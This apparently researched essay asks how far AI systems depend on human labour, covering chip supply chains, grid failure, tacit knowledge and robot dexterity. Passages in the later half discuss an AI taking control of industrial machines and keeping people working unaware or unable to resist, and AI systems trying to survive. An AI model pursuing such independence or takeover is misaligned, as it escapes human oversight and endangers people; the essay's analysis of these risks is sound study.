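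I would not rely much on those totals, because Metzger and colleagues assume the hard step. They expect that after "another couple of decades" of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. They cite Moravec to support this timetable, but his forecasts for robots have been inaccurate. They also leave out the cost of developing the technology and of operating the machines from Earth until they can work alone.

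Alex Ellery, an engineer who has worked on lunar self-replication for years, would rather make the machines simpler. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he argues that closure favours "simplicity over sophistication", with machines built from common rock-forming minerals and chemicals that the factory recycles. He says that adding material from asteroids would permit full physical closure. Researchers disagree about the power source. Ellery chooses nuclear fission because it works through the lunar night, but the NASA team had rejected a nuclear plant as too massive and too difficult to replicate.

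Simplicity makes sense for a mining robot, but it helps an AI population less. The factory might manage with crude controllers, but the AI systems themselves need very large amounts of computing. Unless they can run on something much easier to make than today's chips, they will still need a chip factory, however simple the other machines become.

### Plans and hardware for space

Engineers have built and tested some parts of such an industry. Metzger and colleagues report that NASA and its partners tested lunar excavators and paving machines and, on Mauna Kea in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010, ran chemical plants designed to process lunar soil. The plants NASA developed made only oxygen. According to Borgue and Hein, a 3D printer has been making plastic parts on the International Space Station since 2016, and the company Planetary Resources printed an object from meteorite powder.

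Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro proposed a 20-year development programme whose stages can be used to judge progress so far. As Freitas and Gilbreath describe it, a robot would first assemble a duplicate of itself from finished parts, and the duplicate would have to do the same to show that it could reproduce too. The robot would next assemble other useful products, then work from metal bars and sheets, and finally from ore and soil. The self-replicating hardware that Borgue and Hein reviewed in 2020 used prefabricated parts, which puts it at the first stage. A chemical plant that makes oxygen from soil performs one small part of the last stage, but it lacks the machines that would turn its products into another chemical plant.

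The larger schemes are still proposals. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes robots that would make tools out of an asteroid and use them to turn it into a habitat. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that a crewed lunar outpost and the development of self-expanding industry would together cost less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the space station partners. Most of that money would go to the outpost. The industry could eventually run without people, but the proposal calls it "highly desirable" to have an outpost there while the industry is growing.

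### Cells and microscopic machines

Cells are examples of closed self-reproducing systems. A photosynthetic bacterium can live on sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals, and it makes every part of itself, including the molecular machines that make the parts. It also follows von Neumann's scheme quite closely. Some of its machinery follows the instructions in its DNA to build proteins, and other machinery copies the DNA without carrying out those instructions. Sydney Brenner, one of the founders of molecular biology, went through von Neumann's components in a Web of Stories interview about the history of DNA.

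Cells show that a system can make every machine it depends on from common materials, without a chip factory. Human brains show that intelligence can grow from food. But a bacterium does very little computing, and people depend on many other species for food. Nobody knows how to engineer a living system that could run an AI.

Cotra does not rule out that AI systems could learn to build the tiny self-copying machines she discussed with Lee. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in the necessary laboratory research. She suggests that the AI systems' code might eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines, which could replicate within hours using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. AI production would then no longer need quartz mines, wafer factories or humanoid robots.

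In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Lee replied that biology may do things our technology has no equivalent for. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but we are nowhere near building an artificial bird that is as energy-efficient as a real one and can land on a branch. Conventional manufacturing also can't make a robot finger that heals after a cut, as a human finger does. He therefore thinks the route might take decades, though he expects enough intelligent AI would probably work something out.

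They disagree mainly about how quickly AI far more capable than the best scientists could discover radically new technology. Cells are evidence that such machines are possible, but not of how long it would take to design one. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, puts nanotechnology last, after AI-directed human labour and fully autonomous factories. It also points out that bacteria may be too simple to be useful replicators, which would have to be able to build the larger machines of a modern economy, or at least the machines that build them.

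Until the new machines were ready, the AI systems would still run on ordinary chips and power, and people would probably be helping in the laboratory. The timing matters for Cotra's test because if everyone died halfway through the research, the AI systems would have to finish it before their data centres failed.

### Starting with the Earth's factories

An AI population on Earth would inherit the world's existing mines, power stations and machine tools. This would be a great advantage over a lunar factory, which would have to grow a whole economy from 100 tonnes of equipment. Freitas and Gilbreath think that an industrial economy with people in it clearly has parts closure, because its machines already include the ones that make all the others. Forethought expects robots to reproduce collectively too, through sets of factories.

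The lunar designs have a different advantage in that they could rely on help from people on Earth. Metzger and colleagues rely on remote operators and existing human knowledge. Borgue and Hein leave some of their probe's navigation to controllers on the ground, because they thought in 2020 that AI could not yet manage the mission alone. AI has improved a great deal since then, but Cotra's test requires it to work without any human controllers.

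On Earth, then, the main input that machines cannot supply for themselves is human labour. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a Japanese study from the 1970s that proposed a factory capable of "self-reproduction", in which ten workers would replace about 750, a cut of nearly 99%. Whether the factory could run without those ten would depend on what work they did and on who made the parts and materials it brought in.

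## What work do people still do to keep AI running?

When a chip in an AI data centre fails permanently, a technician replaces it. Making the replacement requires mines, chemical plants and factories on several continents, and people work in all of them. At one step, a few hundred people supply most of the world, while other steps need tens of thousands of workers.

### From the mine to the wafer

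Chip-making uses quartz as the source of silicon and as the material for the crucibles that silicon is melted in. The silicon comes from fairly ordinary quartz. Workers heat this quartz with carbon in furnaces, and chemical plants purify the product into polysilicon. A wafer factory then melts the polysilicon in a crucible, slowly pulls out one large crystal and saws it into wafers. Crucible makers use a much rarer and purer quartz so that the crucible doesn't contaminate the melt. Crucibles also wear out with use. Cotra's sketch of the AI production stack leaves out the crucible.

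Most of the rare quartz comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Vince Beiser, who wrote *The World in a Grain*, estimates that 70% to 90% of the crucibles used worldwide to melt polysilicon for chips contain Spruce Pine quartz, according to Rewind Asheville's *One Spruce Pine high purity quartz maker back operating*. Two companies mine it. One of them, Sibelco, has two ore bodies there, two plants that process the mineral and two that purify it chemically.

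The workforce is small and getting smaller. Sibelco has provided "hundreds of jobs" in the area but has announced a significant cut, according to Our Local Community Online's *Mitchell EDC and Mitchell Chamber Respond to Sibelco Workforce Reduction*. The other company, The Quartz Corporation, has closed one of its plants and is cutting 20 to 30 jobs, as Kay reports in *The Quartz Corporation closes plant at Altapass*. The company blames a slump in the solar industry, which uses the same quartz, so these losses are not evidence of automation.

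These few hundred people would be hard to replace quickly. Yinan Wang, a geologist, told Hunterbrook, a news outlet that discloses trading positions alongside its stories, that Sibelco closely guards its refining process. He thought that even if someone found another good deposit, a plant to refine the quartz would take several months to build. Kay also mentions a report that China has found more than 35 million tons of quartz reserves, which could make the world less dependent on one town.

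### Lithography, fabrication and packaging

The next step is printing circuits onto the wafers, and the most advanced machines for this all come from a Dutch company, ASML. According to ASML's *2025 Annual Report*, it has more than 44,000 full-time staff and 5,100 suppliers, and it sold 535 machines that year, about one for every 80 employees. After the sale, ASML's customer-support engineers use AI in the field to diagnose machines and maintain them before something breaks. The AI makes these engineers more efficient, but they still do the repairs.

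TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, employed 90,557 people at the end of 2025, including 44,690 "professionals" (presumably mostly engineers) and 24,917 technicians. Many of the company's employees have little to do with AI, since TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers that year, including chips for phones and cars. But the total leaves out contractors, such as the more than 1,800 outside security staff who help protect the company's information.

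Machines already do much of the routine work in TSMC's factories. An automated system carries wafers between machines, and AI-based dispatching software routes each batch. Other software inspects the wafers for defects and monitors equipment for signs of failure. People do the less predictable jobs, such as repairing machines, finding out why a batch has failed and developing the next process. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee similarly guessed that most routine tasks in a chip factory were already automated, and that somebody still works the night shift because machines sometimes need fixing.

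A finished AI chip is several chips in one package. Other companies make the memory chips, and TSMC mounts stacks of them with processors on a shared base. Packaging is probably less automated than fabrication, because TSMC is still extending its wafer-handling system to this stage and had to develop a new carrier to do so.

Drivers, pilots and warehouse staff then move the finished packages to factories that build them into servers, and move the servers on to data centres. Construction crews put up the data centre, electricians wire it, and pipefitters install the cooling, which in new AI data centres often means running liquid to every rack. Technicians slide in the servers and connect the cables. Most of these people also work for customers who have nothing to do with AI, so it is hard to say how many of them AI needs.

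### Power

The largest workforce is in energy. The International Energy Agency counted 76 million energy workers in 2024. More than half of them had applied technical jobs, such as electrician, pipefitter or power-line worker, compared with a quarter of workers across the economy.

Not all of the 76 million energy workers supply energy. According to IIR's *World Energy Employment 2025*, the total includes people who make energy use more efficient, and the IEA also tracks jobs in vehicle manufacturing. An AI population could do without people who insulate houses, but it would still need those who run power stations, maintain the grid and supply the fuel. The electricity sector now employs the largest share of energy workers.

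### If everyone disappeared

Suppose everyone died suddenly, as in Cotra's test, and left behind the equipment of 2026. The order in which things would fail is clearer than the timing.

The power supply would probably fail first. Automatic controls would keep many power stations running for a while, but supply has to match demand constantly, and people deal with unexpected problems. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees. The control room's alarm software had failed, so the operators did not notice the problem, and the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. With nobody in any control room, a similar collapse could begin within hours and would be likely within days. Coal stations would also run short of fuel without people to move coal from the yard to the boilers. AI systems with access to the controls might delay the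 collapse, but they could not cut back trees or replace burnt-out transformers.

If the grid failed, data centres would switch to batteries and then to diesel generators, which typically have enough fuel on site for a day or two. Restarting a large grid usually means bringing power stations back one at a time, with crews at the stations and substations. So after the first few days, the only AI systems still running would be those with their own power, perhaps from a nearby dam or a solar farm with large batteries. They could make their power last longer by switching off most of their chips.

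Chip production would stop when the power failed, and most wafers in progress would be ruined. A smaller disruption occurred in 2024, when Hurricane Helene shut both of the Spruce Pine mines, which supply quartz used in chipmaking. Sibelco's site had only minor damage, but it needed repairs, and restoring power was crucial, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*. The company restarted production a little over ten days after the storm, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Quartz mine crucial for making chips reopens*. With no one to reconnect the power, even this minor damage would have closed the mine permanently.

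Wang feared that severe damage at Spruce Pine could stop all semiconductor production within six months. This is one geologist's guess, but it suggests that stocks of quartz and crucibles might last months rather than years. If everyone vanished today, those stocks would hardly matter, because the factories that use them would stop before the stocks ran out. The stocks would matter a great deal if AI systems could already run the grid and the chip factories but people still ran the mine.

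A data centre that kept its power could last much longer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day, while Meta trained a language model on 16,384 GPUs. GPU problems caused more than half of them. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. But restarting a job on other chips does not repair the faulty one. If every GPU problem had destroyed a chip, which is certainly too pessimistic, the cluster would have lost about a tenth of its chips in a year at that rate. Clusters have grown since then, and larger clusters have more failures, though they can also lose more chips before becoming useless.

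By this estimate, chip failures alone would take several years to halve the cluster. Pumps, fans, batteries and power equipment might well fail sooner, and a single such failure could stop thousands of working chips. Nuclear power would not solve the problem, since reactors generally shut down when they lose their grid connection, and most need new fuel every year or two. Cotra's point that AI would need robots just to avoid powering down therefore applies within days at most data centres, and within a few years at even the luckiest.

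### How many people does AI need?

Cotra's guess that AI currently needs tens of millions of people is hard to check. TSMC and ASML together employ only about 135,000. Data centres use between 1% and 2% of the world's electricity, and the same share of the 76 million energy workers counted by the IEA would be roughly 0.8 to 1.5 million people. To reach tens of millions, we would have to include many people further up the supply chain, such as the employees of ASML's 5,100 suppliers and of the suppliers' own suppliers, and the people who grow food for all of them.

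A proportional share could easily be too low. An oil refinery can't run with 2% of its staff just because AI needs 2% of its output, and a crew has to repair a power line whether it supplies one data centre or a whole city. But keeping AI running could also take fewer people than current employment suggests, because many of today's workers are building new capacity or serving other customers. Cotra's guess is reasonable but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

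No one appears to have mapped the whole stack. Cotra told Lee that she wants a map that goes through it step by step and records what people do and what robots do. It would include the number of bodies, machines and power plants needed to sustain an AI population of millions, and an estimate of how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. She suggested starting with how physically automated TSMC and power production are.

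Her question about how many people could drop dead is different from asking how many work in the industry. TSMC could keep making chips for some time without its recruitment staff, whereas losing a few hundred people at Spruce Pine could eventually stop much of the world's chip production. A useful map would therefore need to record both the size of each group of workers and how long it would take to replace.

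In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Yamakawa, of the University of Tokyo, listed 21 "self-sustaining technologies" that AI would need to survive physically, including self-repair, energy supply, resource acquisition and self-replication. He rated the difficulty of each from 1 (people could solve it within a few years) to 5 (it might take over a century). He gave separate ratings for AI with full human support, with remote support, and with no support on Earth or in space. He concluded that AI would probably need more than 100 years to become fully independent without human help, but that help could shorten this considerably.

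The study's weakness is that its ratings came from language models. Yamakawa collected them from versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in five separate runs. Four runs gave broadly similar results, with each technology rated harder as human support decreased. The fifth, a second run with Gemini, reversed the order and rated AI alone in space as the easiest case. Yamakawa suggests reasons this might be true, such as abundant solar energy and fewer regulations, but a simpler explanation is that the model's answers were unreliable. He warns readers not to trust the predictions too much, though he adds that human forecasts often lack clear logic too.

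The list is a poor guide to the amount of work involved. It began as an answer from ChatGPT, which Yamakawa expanded through further dialogue and his own knowledge. Four of the 21 items are machine learning or optimisation methods that researchers were already using, while semiconductor factories appear only as part of one item on manufacturing. Yamakawa's scenario without human support is also harsher than Cotra's. He asks how long AI would take to develop the technologies alone, whereas in her test people can help develop them up to the day they die.

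### Know-how that nobody has written down

Even a complete map of jobs would miss some of what the workers know. Lee asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the industry relies on tacit knowledge, or unwritten practical know-how. For example, thousands of people in Taiwan know that a particular machine needs particular settings to prevent a particular problem. Lee thought much of the economy also relied on tacit knowledge.

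This argument is strong because it does not depend on AI being unintelligent. Lee's survivors would struggle even though they include billions of people, many of them excellent engineers.

Cotra replied that AI systems would already have learned the work, because automating it is profitable. Companies would train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a task repeatedly and is rewarded when it succeeds. She also argued that AI may become generally intelligent enough to recover the knowledge on its own. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

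Lee questioned how much companies would profit from replacing factory workers. They would save the workers' salaries, but he was not sure that a factory would run dramatically faster. Cotra answered that the main benefit would be more factories, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the limit on building them is the expertise of people in Taiwan, which is hard to write down and move to America. If so, companies have a strong reason to automate that expertise, even though it is the hardest knowledge to automate.

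TSMC's annual report has some evidence of both written and unwritten know-how. Employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and the company is converting years of manufacturing experience into standard software processes, so a good deal of its know-how is on record, where an AI could learn from it. But TSMC also bases its staff training on the principle that 70% of learning comes from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and only 10% from formal education. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, so it is weak evidence of how much know-how remains unwritten.

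Cotra's argument from profit works best for TSMC, which is large and makes a product in high demand. It is weaker for a small company that makes one kind of valve for one kind of machine. For jobs at such companies, Cotra's argument relies on general-purpose robots.

The argument from general intelligence is harder to judge, because trial and error in a chip factory is slow. An advanced wafer takes around three months to make, so an AI that changed an early setting might wait weeks to learn whether the change had worked. It could learn faster by running many experiments in parallel, measuring wafers along the way and using simulations. But it would need power and working equipment throughout, which would be scarce if everyone had just died. Cotra's case is much stronger if AI does most of this learning while people are still alive, as she expects.

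### People who follow an AI's instructions

An AI that uses cameras and earpieces to direct human workers still partly depends on people, because it needs them to do physical work even though it no longer needs their expertise.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people would be needed to keep AI running. Cotra suggested that thousands might be enough, working alongside millions of robots, much as a few workers in a highly automated factory still pick things up and put them down. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people, though he later said he did not know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions.

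His main reason was geography. Someone has to be at the mine in Chile when the machine there has a problem it can't handle, and other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables. Even if robots did 99% of each job, the remaining work would be scattered around the world, and one person could not cover it all. He also pointed out that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI would hardly need people, because it could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them.

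If AI needs 50 million workers now and robots took over 99% of the work, 500,000 people would remain. Getting down to 5,000 would require robots to do 99.99%. Lee expects the last 1% to be the hardest, so by his reasoning the step from hundreds of thousands of workers to thousands could take longer than everything before it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle unusual tasks as well as routine ones, so the drop to thousands could come soon after the drop to hundreds of thousands.

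The arrangement also requires people to cooperate. Yamakawa suggests that if an AI's knowledge improved people's lives, they could have good economic reasons to work for the AI, as they do for any employer. He also thinks that humanity might delay developing self-sustaining AI to keep its bargaining power, and that this could cause conflict with AI systems trying to survive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that this dependence would protect us. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had something better. The AI would run on our computers and take control of our industrial machines. It could then use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it needed nothing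 from us. They note that humans started with nothing on the savannah and still built a technological civilisation. A superintelligence would be far more capable and would start with all our industry.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI would not have to build a second economy before it became dangerous. But most of our existing infrastructure would stop within days without the people who run it. An AI that planned to rely on it would have to keep tens of millions of people alive and at work, either unaware of the plan or unable to resist it, until their replacements were ready. How long that took would depend largely on how much a superintelligence could speed up physical work. They say it would not be especially hard, but they give no timetable.

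### More chips, more workers

The rapid construction of data centres, power stations and chip factories is currently increasing the number of people who work in the industries AI depends on.

| TSMC employees | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8,737 | 9,582 | +10% |
| Professionals | 40,477 | 44,690 | +10% |
| Assistant engineers and clerical staff | 10,207 | 11,368 | +11% |
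| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |
| Total | 83,825 | 90,557 | +8% |

TSMC's revenue rose by 32% over the same year, so it earned considerably more per employee. Some of that must reflect higher prices and more valuable chips, and one year of data is too little to establish a trend. The number of technicians barely grew, while the number of professionals rose by a tenth. If this continues, TSMC will depend less on manual work and more on the kind of expertise that Lee thinks is hard to replace.

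ASML plans a net cut of about 1,700 jobs and will remove some leadership roles, according to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1,700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026). The company says it wants simpler processes and faster decisions. But it expects to keep growing in manufacturing and customer support, the departments that build the machines and keep them running.

The shortages of 2026 are mostly in the later steps rather than in raw materials. ASML had record orders because of AI, and heise online's *Lithography systems* describes a crisis in the supply of memory chips. Cotra says that TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two. However, TSMC reports that supply and demand are in balance for wafers, chemicals, gases and its other main materials, and the quartz companies at Spruce Pine are cutting back.

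Skilled workers are scarce too. More than half of the roughly 700 firms, trade unions and educators in the IEA's latest survey reported critical hiring problems. The electricity sector added 3.9 million jobs in five years, and the IEA expects total energy employment to grow by 3.4 to 4.6 million by 2035 under current policies. The workforce is also ageing. For every young worker who joins the grid workforce, 1.4 workers are nearing retirement, and in nuclear power 1.7 are. The IEA calculates that two-thirds of the people the energy sector hires by 2035 will replace retirees.

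Companies that can't find enough electricians have a strong reason to automate the work. So far AI has helped them mainly with permits, safety and training. The IEA finds that AI does little to reduce the need for people in construction, operations and maintenance, because most of those jobs are manual.

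## Can robots take over the physical work?

Electricians, miners and repair crews are among the hardest workers for AI to replace, because they work with their hands in places not designed for machines. Factories have used robot arms for about sixty years, but engineers traditionally had to program every motion in advance. Researchers are now building robots that learn from examples and can attempt some tasks they have never practised.

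### How a general-purpose robot works

Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes control models for other companies' robots, released one called π0.7 in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues describe how it works in *π0.7*. They started with a model of 4 billion weights that had already learned from images and text, and attached a smaller network, the "action expert", to produce the movements. π0.7 receives recent camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". It returns a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the beginning of the sequence, and the cycle repeats with new images. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second.

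Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of the usual method. An operator either moves one robot by hand while an identical one copies it, or uses a virtual-reality headset. The operator repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings.

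If some of those recordings are careful and others clumsy, the network tends to average them. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. With these labels, they could train on failures as well as successes, then prompt the finished model for a fast attempt of the highest quality.

Imitation alone is also unlikely to make a robot much better than its teachers. Reinforcement learning can take it further, because the robot learns from its own attempts. Physical Intelligence had already used reinforcement learning to train specialist models to fold laundry, build boxes and make espresso. It added recordings of those specialists to the training data for π0.7, its general model, which then matched their success rates.

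Robots can practise in simulation too, where a fall does no damage and thousands of copies can train at once. But simulators are worst at modelling some of the things that make manual work difficult, such as friction and the way cloth or cable bends. According to Scientific American, most humanoid robots still learn either in simulators or from teleoperators.

For longer tasks, π0.7 has a planner above the fast controller. The planner breaks "clean the kitchen" into smaller steps, and an image generator draws how the scene should look at the end of each step, giving the controller a target. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence described a memory system that lets its models do tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

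A person can take the planner's place and talk the robot through a job. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test with an air fryer, an appliance that hardly appeared in the training data. When engineers asked the robot to load a sweet potato, it made a few false starts and did part of the task. It did much better when they told it each step aloud. The engineers then trained the planner on those instructions, and the robot could do the job without a coach. This coaching is probably one of the easier human contributions to replace, since a language model could learn to give the same instructions.

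### Unfamiliar kitchens and unfamiliar objects

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it three to six instructions in each test. It followed far more of them than the company's earlier models did. Across all their experiments, it often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from the training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. They admit that "new" is hard to define, because a dataset this large may contain something similar under another label.

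Other groups have reported a wide range of results. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), real robots succeeded at 92.5% of short, familiar tasks with one arm and 72% of tasks that needed two. They scored 82.5% in one test of longer tasks under unfamiliar conditions, but that score includes partial credit for completed steps, and the robots attempted each task only ten times.

The electronics company Xiaomi trained a model on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from real robots, equivalent to about 50 years of full-time work. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that the model had a 57.4% success rate on RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated household tasks, almost 11 percentage points above the previous best. The lowest success rate, 24%, is from *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), which tested π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, on tasks it had not practised. On tasks it had practised,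 π0.5 took meat off a grill every time but never fitted a ring over a square peg.

The tests differ too much for their results to be ranked, but all the results fall well short of the reliability an unattended power station would need. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time at each step of a job will complete ten steps only 11% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete ten steps 90% of the time but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. Robots can often try again, as long as the failed attempt hasn't broken anything.

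Progress has been fast, however. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson thought home robots were 15 years away when he proposed a set of everyday tasks as a "Humanoid Olympic Games" in September 2025. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported that its robots had done the hardest task in three of his five categories and the second-hardest in the other two. The robots used a key, cleaned a greasy pan and went through a self-closing door. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new training data.

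The average success rate was only 52%, though the company did not try to maximise it. A comparison model that had never trained on other robot tasks failed at every task. This is good evidence that general experience of handling objects carries over to new jobs, and Cotra's argument about general-purpose robots depends on this.

Physical Intelligence chose most of these tests itself, so paid work is a useful check. It reports that Ultra, which builds industrial robots, used a Physical Intelligence model to pack real customers' orders and filmed a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time and the shift was eight hours, people helped for about 17 minutes. One person could perhaps look after twenty such robots, but somebody would have to be available all day. Adding data from the company Weave's laundry-folding robots to the training halved the number of times people had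 to step in.

### Is the problem the brain or the body?

In their interview, Cotra and Lee disagreed about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks their brains are a bigger problem than their bodies, and that the same was true of self-driving cars. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that hardware is not the bottleneck at all, and that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

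Binder's best evidence is work that machines have already done under human control. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build structures under water and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Binder says that today's robot hands are better than split hooks, and that robots will not always need hands because an engineer can mount a tool directly on the arm.

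Lee replied that robot bodies fall short as well. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Robots can dance fairly easily, he said, but they have difficulty picking something up without crushing it.

Brooks gives the most detailed version of this argument. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a Swedish experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches and took four times as long.

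Brooks also thinks the robots are learning from the wrong data. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, he argues, partly because engineers already had good ways to record them and pick out the useful information, but nobody has an equivalent for touch. A video of someone's hands does not show how hard they are pressing, and teleoperators get little or no sense of touch from the robot. He adds that no one has made a hand with jointed fingers that is strong and durable enough for industrial use. He concluded in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had said six months earlier that a solution was "a few years away".

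Several people in this debate have money at stake. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. Two researchers at Physical Intelligence, which sells AI for robots, share Cotra's view that intelligence is the bottleneck, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*.

The match experiment partly supports both sides. The woman did light the match, and a robot that works day and night could be four times slower than a person and still be useful for many jobs. But she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, and fumbling is more serious with a live cable or a silicon wafer than with a match. Binder's examples have a similar weakness, because the people in them had crude hands but were not working by sight alone. Someone who uses a cable-operated hook feels the tension through the harness, and many early manipulators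 had mechanical linkages that let operators feel resistance.

π0.7 comes much closer to working by sight alone. Its inputs are camera images and joint positions, and every robot in the study had simple two-jaw grippers, yet it could peel vegetables, fold laundry and make espresso. This favours Binder, at least for jobs in which a camera can see whether the grip is good. Holson had already explained why laundry is one of them. Folding a towel needs little force, and being a centimetre or more out does not matter.

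The Robot Olympics also exposed some limits in the robot's hardware. Physical Intelligence could not attempt the dress-shirt task because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool. Fixing either problem does not seem to require a scientific breakthrough. The company said it should fix the gripper in its next design.

The peg failures, on the other hand, look like a control problem. The task appears to come from RLBench, a simulator in which a motion-planning program can complete it with the same kind of arm.

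A good way to decide between the two views is to have a human expert control the robot. If the expert succeeds where the model fails, the robot needs a better model, but if both fail, it needs a better body or better sensors. Ai and colleagues did something close to this by comparing a model with ten human operators at folding a shirt, using two heavy industrial arms that neither the model nor the operators had used for that task. The operators, who had an average of 375 hours' experience of controlling robots remotely, succeeded 80.6% of the time, and the model succeeded 80% of the time.

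The model was already about as good at that task as a skilled person using the same machine for the first time. The operators would presumably have improved with practice, so the result does not show the limit of what the arms can do. It is also weak evidence about touch, because handling shirts requires little of it.

We need the same comparison on jobs from the AI production stack, such as replacing a pump seal or splicing a cable, with operators who have had weeks to practise. Binder would be largely right if the operators could do these jobs with today's cameras and grippers, while Brooks would be largely right if they could do them only after engineers had added a sense of touch.

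Engineers are starting to give robot hands a sense of touch. AgiLink, a spin-off from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has made more than 15,000 robot hands and recently launched one that senses touch over its whole surface, which City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) calls an industry first. Engineers also have to work out what a robot should learn from its sensors. Brooks praises a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that is working on this by fixing a robot hand to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers with their own and feels some of the force on its joints, while the robot hand records what it touches.

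### Robots shipped and robots at work

Cotra and Lee agreed that humanoid production is worth watching, and it is growing quickly. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 in the same six months, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). For the whole year, Smart Analytics Global forecasts about 60,000 shipments and Counterpoint forecasts more than 50,000.

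It is much harder to find out what the robots are doing. Smart Analytics Global says that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. Counterpoint found that most of the recent growth came from robots that guide visitors, greet customers or serve in shops, while companies were still trying to prove that robots work in factories and warehouses. The two findings are consistent if "commercial" includes these customer service jobs.

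AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of theme parks by the end of 2026. Its rival Unitree sells mainly for research, education and entertainment. Two other Chinese companies show the most promising signs of routine work. IT之家 reports that Galbot's robots have moved from a pilot to daily operation in pharmacies, and that UBTech expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S robots, which it sells mainly to car and electronics factories, in 2026. Even if all 5,000 went straight to work, they would be about a tenth of the year's humanoids. These figures don't measure how many hours the robots work or how often a person has to finish the job.

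Price is probably no longer the main obstacle. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus, according to Binder. In 2025, Forethought estimated that a humanoid costs $30,000 to $150,000. A robot that could do an electrician's job would be cheap at any of these prices.

Lee is more concerned about running the robots once they've been bought. He contrasted a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. His figures were illustrative, but the battery life is realistic, since Unitree advertises about two hours for the G1. UBTech has demonstrated a robot that changes its own battery.

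Manufacturers publish much less about breakdowns. Figure, an American company, is a partial exception. In November 2025 it said that the forearm had been the main point of failure in its robots at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they loaded metal parts for welding. It said the robots had run for more than 1,250 hours, about eight months of full-time work for a person, but we can't tell from that how long they ran between failures. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) quotes AgiBot as saying that building a prototype and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges".

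### Machines that do most of a job

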